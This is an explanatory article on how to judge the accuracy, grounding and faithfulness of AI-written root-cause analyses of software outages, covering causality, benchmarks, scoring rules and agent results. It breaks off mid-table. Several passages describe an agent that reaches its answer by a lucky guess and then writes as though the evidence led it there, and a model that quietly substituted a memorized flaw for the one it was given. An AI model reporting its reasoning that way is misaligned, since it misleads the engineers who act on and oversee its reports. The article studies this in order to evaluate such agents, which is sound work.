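# The accuracy and faithfulness of AI-written root-cause analyses of software failures

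## What a root-cause analysis claims, and what makes it correct

A root-cause analysis is an account of which defect or change started a software failure and how it led to the problems users saw. Engineers have long written these accounts during an outage or in the days after it, and language models now write them too.

A large website is usually a set of separate programs, called services, that send requests to one another over a network. On a shopping site, the front end draws the pages, a cart service records what each customer has picked, and an inventory service counts the stock. When a customer presses "add to cart", the front end calls the cart service, which calls the inventory service, which queries a database. Each caller waits for its answer, so a database failure can stop all three services. An incident is a period in which such a system fails or degrades for its users. The fault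 is the defect or change that starts the incident. The symptom is the visible effect, which often appears in a different service from the fault.

Engineers cannot watch the services directly, so they work from telemetry, the records a system keeps about itself. Telemetry consists of metrics (numbers over time, such as errors per minute), logs (lines of text that programs write as they run) and traces (records of which service called which, and how long each call took). In *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assembled a benchmark of 90 incidents from public datasets, and each incident has between 37,000 and 5.6 million rows of telemetry.

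An agent is a language model that works through such data in steps. It issues a query, reads the result, chooses the next query, and finally writes its diagnosis. The model gets data only through a surrounding program, the harness, which also carries out its actions. Some harnesses leave every choice to the model and others fix part of the investigation in advance, so the same model can receive different evidence in different harnesses. The agent's trajectory is the full record of a run, including its messages, queries and results.

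### An invented incident

The following incident is invented. A shopping site's inventory database accepts up to 100 connections at once. At 14:02 a release (a new version of the site's software or settings) cuts that limit to 10. The inventory service needs far more than 10 at that hour, so its requests queue for a free connection and time out. The cart service then fails because it can't get stock counts. At 14:05 the front end begins returning errors to customers. Meanwhile the payment service, which has no defect, keeps retrying its unanswered requests to the cart service for order totals, and these retries make the tallest spike on any chart.

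Root causes as quiet as this database also appear in test data. In one case that Bi and colleagues followed closely, the cart service failed because the network refused its calls to the inventory service, which raised no errors itself. An agent that wrote its own database queries counted failing calls by service and found that cart was failing. It then found 1,291 log lines recording refused connections to inventory, saw that inventory's traffic had dropped from about 1,450 requests a minute to none, and named inventory as the root cause. A more tightly scripted agent followed the chain of calls down from the front end but stopped at cart, because its script inspected only the calls a service received and inventory was no longer receiving any.

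### The separate claims in a report

A diagnosis of the invented incident contains at least five claims, and each can be wrong on its own.

| Claim | Correct version | A wrong version |
|---|---|---|
| Place | The inventory database's connection setting | The payment service |
| Mechanism | Requests queue for 10 connections and time out | The database's disk is too slow |
| Propagation path | Database, inventory, cart, front end | Database, inventory, payment, front end |
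| Timing | The limit fell at 14:02, and customers saw errors from 14:05 | Everything began at 14:05 |
| Trigger | The 14:02 release | A surge of shoppers |

Errors in different rows have different consequences. An engineer who identifies the right place but the wrong mechanism may move the database to faster disks without ending the outage. One who identifies both correctly but misses the trigger may raise the limit by hand, only for the next release to set it back to 10.

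Fault localization, or identifying where a fault is, is the part of a root-cause analysis that researchers most often score. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026) grades the location of a fault and its type separately, and adds a loose check on the propagation path, which only requires the path to follow connections that exist in a graph of the system. A route through the payment service could pass if the services really do call one another, even though the failure never travelled that way. In *Beyond Fault Localization*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard by working out the route each fault actually took in 500 test incidents. Even among runs that named the right service, the best of ten combinations of agent and model averaged only 0.67 for recovering the links between services, where 1 means a perfect match. Agents are better at spotting that a service looks abnormal,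 which takes one odd reading, than at establishing that its trouble came from a particular neighbor, which requires inferring direction.

*From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (Porbeck, Adriano and Giese, 2026) gives a useful standard for the mechanism, which is that a failure explanation should state which program elements and conditions made the failure occur and what would have to change for it to disappear. "Ten connections could not handle the afternoon's requests, and restoring the limit to 100 will clear the queue" does both and gives the reader something to try, while "The inventory database failed" does neither.

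### What it means to call something the cause

Under the usual counterfactual test, something is a cause of a failure if the failure would not have happened without it. The cut to the limit passes this test because the front end would have kept working if the limit had stayed at 100. The payment service's retries do not pass, since customers would still have seen errors without them. The retries and the customers' errors rise together only because the failing cart service produces both. *Applications of Causality in Software Testing* (Ma and Eisty, 2026), a review of 27 studies, describes the same problem in testing, where two signals can move together without either affecting the other. An analyst can check whether one affects the other by asking what would happen to one if somebody changed the other.

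Andreas Zeller's *Causes and Effects in Computer Programs* (2003) starts from this test and points out that it counts far too many things as causes, since the failure would not have happened without electricity or without the program's entire code. Zeller instead compares the world in which the failure occurs with the closest possible world in which it does not. The actual cause is the difference between them, which should be as small as possible. If changing one setting from 10 to 100 would prevent the failure, that setting is a better candidate than electricity, because a world without electricity would differ from ours in countless other ways.

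With an ordinary program, engineers can automate this comparison. *Locating Causes of Program Failures* (Cleve and Zeller, 2005) demonstrates this on a small sorting program. Given 9, 8 and 7, the program correctly prints 7 8 9. Given 11 and 14, it prints 0 11. Cleve and Zeller paused both runs at the same line and found 12 differences between the values in memory. They copied half of the differing values from the failing run into the good run and let it continue. The output stayed correct, so those six differences did not cause the failure. Repeating the search on the rest left a single value, the third slot of the list, which held 7 in the good run and 0 in the failing run. Setting that slot to 0 in the good run produced the failure (0 8 9), and setting it to 7 in the failing run removed it (7 11).

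The third slot is a cause of the failure, but nothing is wrong with the slot itself. The program had only two numbers to sort and should never have read a third slot. The defect is in an earlier line, which gives the sorting routine a list length that is one too large. Before that line runs, whether the program fails depends on the count of inputs. Afterwards it depends on the third slot, and later on other variables. Cleve and Zeller call these changes cause transitions and treat them as good places to look for the defect. The invented incident has a similar sequence: the setting, then the shortage of connections, then the missing stock counts. Each is a cause of the errors at 14:05, so a report that stops at the missing stock counts is correct about a cause but doesn't identify the defect.

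The plain counterfactual test can also reject a real cause. Suppose a maintenance job due at 14:05 would have locked the stock table and brought the site down, but it never ran because it could not get one of the ten connections. The site would then have failed even without the cut, so the cut does not count as a cause under the test. The definition in *Quantifying Harm* (2022) fixes this by letting the investigator hold some facts as they actually were. If the limit is restored but the job still does not run, the site stays up, so the cut counts as a cause. The definition is also contrastive, meaning that it compares one value with a specific alternative. Setting the limit to 10 rather than 100 caused the outage, but setting it to 10 rather than 5 did not.

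Zeller concludes that engineers can know something is a cause only by changing it and seeing the failure go away. Reading code can reveal errors, watching a run yields facts, and comparing runs turns up anomalies, but none of these establishes a cause. An agent that only queries telemetry is observing and comparing, so by Zeller's standard it can propose a cause but not prove one, however confidently it writes. An engineer proves the cause by restoring the limit and seeing the errors stop. Even that proof is weaker than in the sorting program, because Zeller's argument relies on runs that engineers can repeat exactly, and nobody can rerun the site as it was at 14:05, with the same customers. If traffic happened to fall just as the limit went back up, the site might have recovered by itself.

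### Whether complex failures have a root cause at all

In *How Complex Systems Fail*, a short treatise on hazardous systems such as hospitals and power plants, the physician Richard Cook rejects the idea of a root cause. Such systems have layers of defenses, so a catastrophe occurs only when several small failures coincide, each necessary but none sufficient alone. Cook argues that calling one of them the root cause reflects a social need to assign blame more than technical understanding. Hindsight adds to the problem by making warning signs seem more obvious than they were at the time.

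The invented incident supports Cook's point. The limit fell to 10, but three other conditions also mattered: no check before the release compared the new limit with normal demand, the release reached every server at once, and the cart service had no stored stock counts to fall back on. All four pass the counterfactual test, because without any one of them customers might have noticed nothing. Zeller's comparison of 14:01 with 14:05 narrows the list. It excludes the missing fallback, which was also missing at 14:01, when the site worked. But the investigator chose to compare with 14:01. If the comparison were instead with a rival shop that survived the same mistake because it had a fallback, the missing fallback would be the difference.

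Engineers who still use the term "root cause" mean something modest by it. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter of its guide to running large services, defines a root cause as a defect in a software or human system whose repair gives confidence that the event won't happen again in the same way. An incident can have several, each worth repairing. On this view, a diagnosis has to name a change that would have prevented the failure, or one that will end it, but it need not name the only cause. During an outage, ending the failure matters more. A 2020 study in ACM Queue of how Google's engineers debug found that responders on call for many services first isolate where the problem is, and often turn to the logs only if they are still unsure how best to mitigate it.

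A change of one kind is not always a change of the other. Serving customers yesterday's stock counts would end the errors but leave the limit at 10, so Zeller would class it as a workaround. A check before each release would have prevented the outage but would not help at 14:06. The answer to Cook therefore works for a reader who wants to restore the site or stop this particular failure from recurring, but it is less useful to one who wants a safer system. Cook would reply that the exact same failure was unlikely to recur anyway, since the mix of hidden flaws keeps changing, and Google more or less concedes this with the phrase "in the same way".

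How far down the causal chain to go also depends on who is asking. Google's chapter notes that one person's symptom is another person's cause. The front-end team can stop at the cart service's failure, but the cart team needs to know why the service failed. Graders therefore have to choose a level beforehand, and a benchmark that accepts only one answer will mark some defensible diagnoses wrong.

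### Accurate, grounded and faithful

Suppose the agent's report on the invented incident names the connection limit as the root cause. To decide whether to believe it, a reader has to ask three questions, and a good answer to one does not guarantee a good answer to the others.

A diagnosis is *accurate* if its claims match what happened. A report that blames the payment service because its retries spiked highest is inaccurate if something else caused the failure.

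A diagnosis is *grounded* if the agent inspected evidence for it in the telemetry or the code. An agent could see the front end's errors, notice a release at 14:02, and guess that somebody had changed a database setting, without ever opening the database's records. If the guess were correct, it would be by luck. *DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2026) describes two runs that differ in this way. A company's dashboard shows daily revenue of $124 million instead of the correct $127 million, and no error appears anywhere. The cause is an exchange-rate table that is serving the previous day's figures. Both agents name that table. One inspected the rates and the payments that depend on them, and traced the figures through to revenue. The other read only the dashboard figure and a build log, and then guessed. Scoring only the final answer gives both agents the same score, but the guess leaves an engineer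 about to act with no evidence to check it against and no reason to expect the agent's next answer to be right.

A report is *faithful* if it states the evidence and reasoning that actually produced the agent's answer. Suppose the agent makes its lucky guess from the release time, and only afterwards queries the database and finds all ten connections in use. It then writes that the exhausted connections led it to the release. The diagnosis is accurate, and it is now grounded because the agent did inspect good evidence, but the report is unfaithful because the agent had reached its answer before it saw that evidence. A reader would think the agent had worked from evidence to cause, and might trust it on a harder incident where such a guess would fail.

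Research on citations makes the same distinction. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) considers a model that answers "Berlin" when asked for the capital of Germany and cites a document that confirms it. The citation is correct, but it is unfaithful if the model produced the answer from its training and then looked for a document to match. A reader would see the same text either way. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) shows the difference in an experiment. A small open model answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then pasted four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the Ledger article was still there.

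An analysis can also faithfully report bad reasoning. For example, "I chose the payment service because its retries rose the most" may accurately describe how the model reached a wrong diagnosis, and it is useful because an engineer can see at once where the reasoning failed. An analysis that is convincing but unfaithful is more dangerous. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) calls the convincing quality plausibility and warns against mistaking it for faithfulness. Some papers use "faithful" differently, to mean that the cited source supports an answer, which is closer to grounding.

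Accuracy and grounding can be checked against records outside the model. Faithfulness is harder to check because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. Researchers rely on indirect tests, such as altering a piece of evidence and seeing whether the answer changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that such tests rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions across tasks and models.

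## Choosing a test whose answers can be trusted

An evaluator needs incidents with known causes to measure how often an agent's diagnoses are accurate. A benchmark supplies these, along with the telemetry the agent may read and a rule for scoring its answers. The recorded causes, called the ground truth, can be wrong. If they are, or if the telemetry holds no trace of the fault, an agent that investigates well will still lose marks.

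### Where the answers come from

Evaluators get ground truth by breaking a test system on purpose (fault injection), collecting past incidents that engineers have labelled with a cause, or looking up the code change that fixed a bug.

An evaluator who injects a fault into a system knows what the fault is but not how it affected the system. For *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) injected 9,152 faults into an open-source ticket-booking system with 50 services, and 84.4% of them had no effect noticeable to users. Nearly all the attempts to overload a processor or fill up memory failed. The application ran normally under weak overloads, and the operating system killed the programs causing strong ones. Other faults were in functions that the simulated customers never called. Fang and colleagues kept only the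 1,430 cases in which users saw errors or delays. If they had kept every injection, most of the benchmark's cases would have contained no failure for agents to explain.

An injected fault can also cause a different problem from the one its label names. In *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis*, Cai, Nie and colleagues (2026) describe a case where pressure on a processor unexpectedly made the system kill a program for lack of memory. An agent that correctly reported a memory problem there would be marked wrong if graded against the label. The researchers therefore repeated each injection several times and had three engineers independently label what the telemetry showed, with a senior engineer settling disagreements. They also warn that injected faults are cleaner than real ones, which often combine several causes or build up over a long time.

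Past incidents are realistic, but nobody planted the fault, so the label is somebody's diagnosis. If the engineers in the invented incident had raised the connection limit and stopped investigating, they might have recorded a low limit as the cause and never mentioned the 14:02 release. Experts can also disagree about what telemetry shows. Gopal and Krishnan (2026), in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, gave two working engineers the correct answers to 30 questions about test incidents and asked whether the evidence identified each answer. On the 27 questions that both engineers decided, they agreed 85% of the time, with a kappa of 0.625, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Many of the disagreements were over terminated processes, because one engineer recognized a restart in the pattern of activity and the other did not.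 A label based on one engineer's old incident report deserves a check by a second engineer.

For bugs in code, the evaluator can use the commit (the recorded change to a program's files) that fixed the bug, and treat the files it changed as the correct location. The advantage over a written label is that anyone can run the program with and without the change to see whether the failure goes away. But a commit records one repair, and often several would work. In the sorting program that Cleve and Zeller studied, a programmer could correct the list length where the program passes it to the sorting routine, or subtract one inside the routine. If the commit made one of these repairs, an agent that pointed to the location of the other would lose marks for a good answer. Programmers also tidy up other code in the same commit, which adds files unrelated to the bug to the ground truth.

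OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the public grader for SEC-bench Pro, a security benchmark, could not attribute flaws accurately enough, which limited how high scores could go. In the benchmark, an agent must find a flaw in a browser's JavaScript engine and write a program that triggers it. The grader runs that program against patched and unpatched versions of the engine to decide whether the flaw lies in the expected files. OpenAI added a second agent that reads the first agent's trajectory and checks whether repairing the expected files stops the attack.

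Another drawback of published fixes is that a model may have memorized them. In a different security test, the Astra model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled another published flaw in the same software and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a version of the test from flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff. Evaluators of diagnoses can likewise use recent bugs or private ones.

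### Turning a diagnosis into a score

The commonest score is first-answer accuracy, written Acc@1, Top@1 or PR@1:

Acc@1 = incidents whose first answer is a true cause ÷ all incidents

Bi and colleagues count an unanswered incident as a miss, so an agent cannot raise its score by staying silent on hard cases. When an incident has two causes, naming either one first is enough. Exact match is stricter:

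Exact match = incidents whose reported causes are exactly the true causes ÷ all incidents

An agent that blames the inventory database first and the payment service second gets full marks on Acc@1 and none on exact match. OpenRCA, a public benchmark of 335 cases from a telecom system, a bank and an online market, uses an all-or-nothing score similar to exact match. Gopal and Krishnan explain that in each case the agent must identify some combination of the faulty component, the type of fault and its start time to within 60 seconds. An answer gets the full score only if every requested item is right, and gets nothing if it lists the wrong number of causes.

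Neither formula covers the propagation path. For that, evaluators treat the path as a graph in which each component is a node and each link from one component to the next is an edge. They then calculate an F1 score, which falls both when the agent leaves out true items and when it adds false ones:

F1 = 2 × correct items reported ÷ (items reported + true items)

In the invented incident, the true path runs from the database to inventory, then to cart, then to the front end, which makes four nodes and three edges. Suppose an agent names the database as the cause but leaves out inventory, giving the path as database to cart to front end. Its first answer is right, so Acc@1 is 1. All three nodes it reported are correct, so Node F1 is 2 × 3 ÷ (3 + 4), or 0.86. Of the two edges it reported, only cart to front end is correct, so Edge F1 is 2 × 1 ÷ (2 + 3), or 0.40. By leaving out inventory, the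 agent missed two of the three true edges and added a false one.

Two other reports on the same incident show how these scores can mislead.

| Reported cause and path | Acc@1 | Exact match | Node F1 | Edge F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database: database, cart, front end | 1 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| Database: database, inventory, payment, front end | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Cart: cart, front end | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

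The report that stops at the cart service has the best Edge F1 of the three, even though it names the wrong cause, because the only link it includes is correct. Edge F1 also gives similar scores to the report that skips a step and the one that wrongly includes the healthy payment service in the failure's path, though the second could mislead an engineer far more. A path score is useful only alongside Acc@1, and a low path score is a reason to check which edges are wrong.

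All of these scores depend on how precisely the agent must name a component. A service usually runs as several identical copies, called pods, and a fault may affect one copy or all of them. Cai and colleagues treat the service "emailservice" and its pod "emailservice-0" as different answers. Bi and colleagues accept a pod as a correct answer when the ground truth names its service. Gopal and Krishnan tested a published agent called RCLAgent on 70 OpenRCA cases, and it named the right component in 8 of them, or 14 when they ignored the pod numbers.

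### Scoring free text

Component names are easy to compare, but describing a mechanism takes a sentence or two, and two correct descriptions may share few words. One solution is a deterministic scorer, a fixed rule that always gives the same answer the same mark. In AIOps 2025, one of the two datasets that Cai and colleagues released, the scorer looks for any of several listed phrases, such as "CPU saturation" or "high CPU utilization". If it finds none, it falls back on a numerical measure of similarity in meaning. It reads only the first 20 words, so an agent cannot score by listing every plausible fault. Such rules take little compute, but they are crude, and a search for phrases could give full marks to "this was not CPU saturation".

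The alternative is to have a language model judge whether the answer means the same as the ground truth. A judge can accept "the service ran out of database connections" in place of "requests queued for ten connections". But it may give a different verdict when run again, or score a fluent answer above a correct one, so the evaluator has to compare its marks with human marks. Gopal and Krishnan did this for a model that judged why an agent had gone wrong. On 30 questions, its verdicts matched those of their two engineers with kappas of 0.704 and 0.920. That is at least as close as the engineers came to each other, but the sample is too small to support a stronger conclusion. The same model marked 14 of 70 diagnoses as fully correct, while the benchmark's fixed rule passed 12.

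A sensible approach is to check places, times and numbers with fixed rules and use a judge only for the mechanism. A judge that can run a test, as in SEC-bench Pro, gives stronger evidence than one that only reads.

### Labels for the evidence

A correct final answer may still be a guess, so some benchmarks also record the evidence that an agent should find on the way. Each of the 400 cases in AIOps 2025 has a list of key observations, 4.7 on average, such as a jump in one service's processor use. The scorer counts how many of them appear in the agent's account of its reasoning:

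Evidence coverage = expected observations cited ÷ all expected observations

Cai and colleagues went further with RCA-100, a set of 103 cases. Each label is a chain of three or four steps from cause to impact, and each step has checks. In one case, errors in a payment service spread to checkout and then to the operation that places an order. The agent has to report an error count of at least 882 at each of these three steps, so mentioning errors in general is not enough. Nearly all of the dataset's 661 checks include a number.

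The headline scores give this evidence little weight. In AIOps 2025, location and fault type are worth 40 points each, evidence coverage 10, and brevity 10. An agent that guesses the location and fault type correctly in five steps or fewer, but cites no relevant evidence, would score 90 out of 100. In RCA-100, a similar guess would score 70. The brevity points also discourage careful investigation, because they shrink as the average account grows past five steps. An agent that averages ten steps loses about 6 of them, more than half of what perfect evidence coverage would add. An evaluator who cares about grounding should therefore use the evidence score instead of the total.

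Cai and colleagues acknowledge that evidence labels may omit a valid route to the right cause, and an agent that takes that route will then get too little credit. An agent may also mention an observation without relying on it, so a high evidence score does not show that a report is faithful.

### What guessing and simple rules can achieve

An evaluator can't interpret a score without knowing what an agent could get by guessing. For each of the 90 incidents in their RCAtlas benchmark, Bi and colleagues calculated the chance that a component picked at random from the full list would count as correct. The median was 3.45%, and the range was 0.25% to 16.7%. Guessing can be easier than such figures suggest, however, when faults occur in only a few of the listed components. RCAEval, a widely used collection of 735 cases, has faults in only five services per system, so anyone who knew which five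 could be right 20% of the time by guessing among them, without looking at the telemetry.

Scores from different systems are also hard to compare because the odds of guessing correctly differ. Gopal and Krishnan put the chance of guessing both the component and the fault type at about 1 in 840 for OpenRCA's online market and 1 in 112 for its bank.

Simple rules do much better than guessing. Fang and colleagues wrote a program called SimpleRCA that raises an alert when a metric leaves its usual range, when a service becomes several times slower than normal, or when its logs fill up with words such as "ERROR". It then names the service with the most alerts as the root cause. On seven of 11 public datasets, SimpleRCA had a higher Acc@1 than the published method it was compared with. Six of those results are weaker evidence than they look, because the comparison was with BARO, which uses only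 metrics, while SimpleRCA could also use logs. Against methods that use more kinds of data, SimpleRCA scored higher on one dataset (0.93 to 0.87), slightly lower on two, and clearly lower on two where, according to Fang and colleagues, the test cases closely resembled the training cases.

The rules do well because most of the test incidents are obvious. Fang and colleagues sorted 737 cases by where the strongest symptoms appeared. In 68% of them, only the service with the fault showed strong symptoms, so picking the service with the worst symptoms was enough. In another 18%, no service showed strong symptoms, which left little evidence to use. Only 14% resembled the invented incident, in which a healthy service shows the tallest spike. On Fang and colleagues' own, harder benchmark, SimpleRCA's Acc@1 was 0.28, and the best of 11 published methods, all statistical programs or trained networks,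 reached only 0.37. Language models tend to do better, and six of the eight language-model methods that Bi and colleagues ran on their own benchmark, RCAtlas, beat SimpleRCA. But a new agent's score on one of the older datasets is little evidence of its skill unless simple rules do badly on the same incidents.

### Incidents that nobody could solve

Some benchmarks have the opposite problem: they include incidents that no investigator could diagnose from the data supplied. To screen out such cases when building RCAtlas, Bi and colleagues examined 542 of the 2,359 cases in eight public collections and accepted 348. The most common reason for rejection, in 69 cases, was trouble before the fault or another fault close by, which left no healthy period for comparison. In 56 cases they found no evidence of the fault in the telemetry, in 38 the data were incomplete, and in 37 the fault began too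 late in the recording. Some cases had more than one of these problems. They also deleted log lines and other traces left by the fault-injection tools, because these would have revealed the answer.

Before running any agent, they chose 90 of the cases that passed, covering a range of systems and faults. When they later studied the hardest incidents, they found that agents had missed three because of problems with the data that screening had not caught. In one of these, the fault had left almost no trace. Screening can also make a benchmark too easy by removing hard cases that could be solved. Bi and colleagues rejected a case for lack of evidence only if neither an automatic check nor a language model could find any, but an expert might have found evidence in some of those cases.

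Gopal and Krishnan asked whether an agent's mistakes on OpenRCA came from its reasoning or from the data. They ran an agent on 70 cases from the online market, then gave a second agent the correct answers and told it to look for a chain of evidence leading to each one. If a chain existed, they classified the mistake as a reasoning gap, and otherwise as ambiguous data.

| Outcome | Cases out of 70 |
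|---|---|
| Correct | 14 |
| Reasoning gap | 28 |
| Ambiguous data | 1 |
| Mixed (the verdict differed between component, fault type and start time) | 27 |

Of the agent's 130 mistakes, counted item by item, only 10 came from ambiguous data, and eight of those concerned the type of fault. This suggests that better reasoning could raise scores on OpenRCA substantially, but the figures probably understate how ambiguous the benchmark's data is. Someone who already knows the answer can often find evidence that fits it, even if the same evidence would also fit other answers. Gopal and Krishnan accept this and treat their count of ambiguous cases as a minimum. They also found that the faults in these cases began a median of 26.6 minutes apart, while each case covers 30 minutes of telemetry, so signs of one fault often appear in the data for another.

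OpenAI also cited unsolvable problems when it retired OPQA, a test in which models diagnosed research and engineering problems that had held up the company's own staff. On review, OpenAI found that some of the problems could not be solved under the test's conditions, which made the results hard to interpret. If 5 of 20 problems are unsolvable, for example, a perfect agent scores 75%, and an agent that scores 60% has solved four-fifths of the solvable problems. An evaluator who doesn't know about the five will underrate that agent. A real problem can easily become unsolvable when it is made into a test, for instance if the engineer who solved it had asked a colleague or rerun an experiment and the test allows neither. OpenAI's newer set of tests includes 41 real bugs from its research experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix.

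### The choices, in order

An evaluator who is choosing or building a test can take the decisions in this order, since each one limits the next.

1. Decide what people will do with the diagnosis. If it only determines which team gets the call, the test can score the service. If someone will reverse a release because of it, the test also has to score the trigger.

2. Pick incidents that resemble the ones the agent will face. A company's own past incidents are the closest match, and the model is unlikely to have seen them in training. Injected faults can fill in the kinds of failure that the company has rarely had.

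3. Check that each incident is solvable before any agent runs. An engineer who doesn't know the answer should try it with the agent's data and tools. If that engineer fails, a second one who does know the answer should look for the missing evidence, so that hard incidents stay in and impossible ones come out.

4. Fix what the agent is told. In one of Gopal and Krishnan's tests, a simple ranking by size of anomaly put the right component in its top three 64.3% of the time when it knew whether to look at machines, services or pods. Without that hint the figure was 14.3%. An engineer on call gets no such hint.

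5. Choose the scores, and report them separately. Acc@1 and exact match cover the cause, Edge F1 covers the path, and evidence coverage helps to expose lucky guesses. If a language model judges any of the text, people should mark a sample of the same answers.

6. Run a random guesser and a set of simple rules on the same incidents, and use enough incidents to tell the agent apart from them. With 90 incidents and an accuracy near 50%, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way.

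## Accuracy on incidents in running systems

Early results were poor. In *OpenRCA*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested language models on that benchmark's 335 failures. The best result came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved 11.3% of them using an agent called RCA-agent. With the same agent, GPT-4o solved 9.0% and Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 2.7%. RCA-agent uses a language model in two roles: one decides what to look at next, and the other writes and runs the Python code to do it.

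Under the benchmark's all-or-nothing scoring, accuracy fell as questions required more items. With Claude, the agent solved 16.8% of the questions that required one item (component, fault type or start time), 9.1% of those that required two, and none that required all three. Accuracy was this low even though the prompt listed every possible component and fault type and gave the number of failures to find.

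Finding the right data was only part of the difficulty. Xu and colleagues also tested Claude without the agent, giving it minute-by-minute samples of the 53 kinds of metric, out of 1,263, that engineers had selected as useful, and it solved 5.4% of the cases. Agents also did poorly on another benchmark of the time, which asked them to resolve incidents. Jha reports in *ITBench* that they succeeded in 11.4% of the scenarios about keeping services running.

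These figures come from models that are now old. LLM Stats' *OpenRCA*, a page of benchmark scores, lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 34.9%, about three times the 2025 result under the same all-or-nothing scoring rule.

### Fifteen methods on the same 90 incidents

Researchers usually test a new agent on their own data against a few other methods, so published scores are hard to compare. In October 2026, Bi and colleagues ran 15 methods on the 90 incidents in RCAtlas. Every method received the same inputs: telemetry, a list of the system's components, the period of the incident and a healthy period before it. The main score was first-answer accuracy (PR@1).

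Three of the methods are simple harnesses that leave the investigation, or at least the reasoning, to the model. One of these is Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, which Bi and colleagues gave a folder of telemetry and a short task description. Five are specialist agents from published papers, whose programs set some of the steps in advance. The remaining seven use no language model and mostly rank components by statistical signs of trouble.

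The table shows averages over three inexpensive models: GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

| Method | How it investigates | PR@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | The model writes its own analysis code | 77.2% |
| SQL agent | The model writes its own database queries | 72.8% |
| One-shot | The model reads one package of evidence, selected by rules | 65.3% |
| FoA | The model works through written procedures | 53.3% |
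| RCAgent | A main model consults expert roles, with fixed summary steps | 49.3% |
| RCA-Agent (from OpenRCA) | One model role directs, another writes code | 43.3% |
| NSigma (best without a language model) | Statistics rank the metrics that rose most | 38.9% |
| DecompRCA | The model reorders a short list that a program has made | 28.5% |
| mABC | Several model roles follow the chain of calls and vote | 15.6% |
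| Random ranking | None | 5.5% |

RCD, the weakest method without a language model, scored 5.9%, barely above random. Statistical methods were competitive on one kind of fault, in which a component had run short of a resource such as memory. NSigma was right on 62% of these, close to the 65% for one-shot with Luna. When the evidence was in logs, traces or system events, as with outages and bad configurations, NSigma fell to 15%, while Codex and the SQL agent reached 67% with Luna.

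The simple harnesses' lead is mostly too large to be explained by the choice of incidents. On every model tested with both, Codex and the SQL agent beat the best specialist agent by 14 to 24 percentage points. One-shot's lead is less certain, and on Luna it was small enough to be due to chance. The order within the top group is also uncertain, because Codex never ran on Haiku and nearly tied with the SQL agent on Luna (68.9% to 68.5%). Three runs of Codex with Luna on the same incidents scored 62%, 69% and 76%, so a single run of a weak model is a poor basis for choosing between agents.

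Stronger models scored higher and more consistently. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GPT-6.1 Sol or GPT-6 Astra, the simple harnesses reached 74–87%. When Bi and colleagues repeated the test with Luna, about a third of the incidents were solved in some runs but missed in others. With Sol, that share fell to 7–8%. Good results were also possible at low cost or in little time. Codex with Luna cost less than a cent per incident, and the SQL agent with Sol took 45 seconds. The best single run, Sol in Codex with extra reasoning, reached 88.9% at about 26 cents and nearly five minutes per incident.

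Accuracy also depended on where the fault was. Averaged over the inexpensive models, Codex was right in 81.4% of the incidents with a faulty service but only 63.6% of those with a faulty machine. Agents usually mentioned the right machine and then blamed a program running on it.

### How a fixed procedure missed the decisive log line

The incident in which the cart service could not reach inventory shows how these methods can differ. Inventory received no requests because its network address no longer led to any running copy of the service. The SQL agent found the refused connections in the logs. Bi and colleagues followed each method through the incident using Luna.

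One-shot received the decisive evidence without searching. Its package of 136 items included a log message from cart about inventory refusing the connection. The message's count rose from 43 before the fault to 609 during it. The model named inventory in all three runs. Codex needed seven commands. It compared every component before and during the fault, then read the logs from the minutes around the onset. Those logs showed inventory answering until 01:59:22 and refusing cart from 01:59:23.

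FoA chooses among 12 written procedures according to the type of fault, and only four of them include reading logs. Luna described the problem as a "microservice incident", which matched a general procedure that checks metrics, incoming requests and traces. The agent therefore never found the refused connections, and it named cart as the root cause after one round.

mABC is the scripted agent that followed the calls down from the front end and stopped at cart. NSigma missed inventory as well, because it looks for metrics that rise and the telling change was a fall in inventory's requests. That metric came 372nd out of 373.

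In FoA's original design, the alert includes the type of fault, which determines the procedure to use. Bi and colleagues withheld the type because it would have given away part of the answer, and Luna then fell back on the general procedure in 69 of the 90 incidents. A company whose alerts reliably identify the type of fault might get better results. Even without the type, FoA with Luna was right on 93% of faults in application code, and it beat every other method on the 12 incidents from the dataset that includes the cart case.

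Bi and colleagues also measured the share of each agent's model calls that its program fixes in advance. The share was zero for the simple harnesses and between 10% and 100% for the specialist agents, but specialists with a smaller share were not consistently more accurate. The agents also differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't show that the fixed steps caused the lower scores. Removing the fixed steps from one agent and running it again would test this directly.

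### Nine agents on 500 incidents

In a larger study from August 2026, Lu and colleagues found a similar gap using different incidents. They ran nine agents on 500 cases from the benchmark that Fang and colleagues had built on a ticket-booking system. All nine agents used Qwen3.5 Plus, and one was run again with Claude Sonnet 4.6, for a total of 5,000 runs. An answer counted as correct if it named the faulty service.

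Three general-purpose agents scored highest when running on Qwen. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reached 79.6%, and two agents designed for long research tasks, ThinkDepth.ai and AIQ, reached 79.2% and 77.6%. TaskWeaver, a general agent that follows a fixed plan, reached 65.2%. The five agents built for root-cause analysis scored lowest, at 42.6% to 53.4%. With Sonnet in place of Qwen, ThinkDepth.ai rose to 90.0%, but its cost per incident rose from $0.21 to $4.64.

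Lu and colleagues found that accuracy fell as the distance between the fault and the symptom grew. They measured distance as the number of links on the shortest route from the faulty service to the one that raised the alarm. The invented incident has three such links.

| Agent and model | 2 links | 3 links | 4 links | 5 links |
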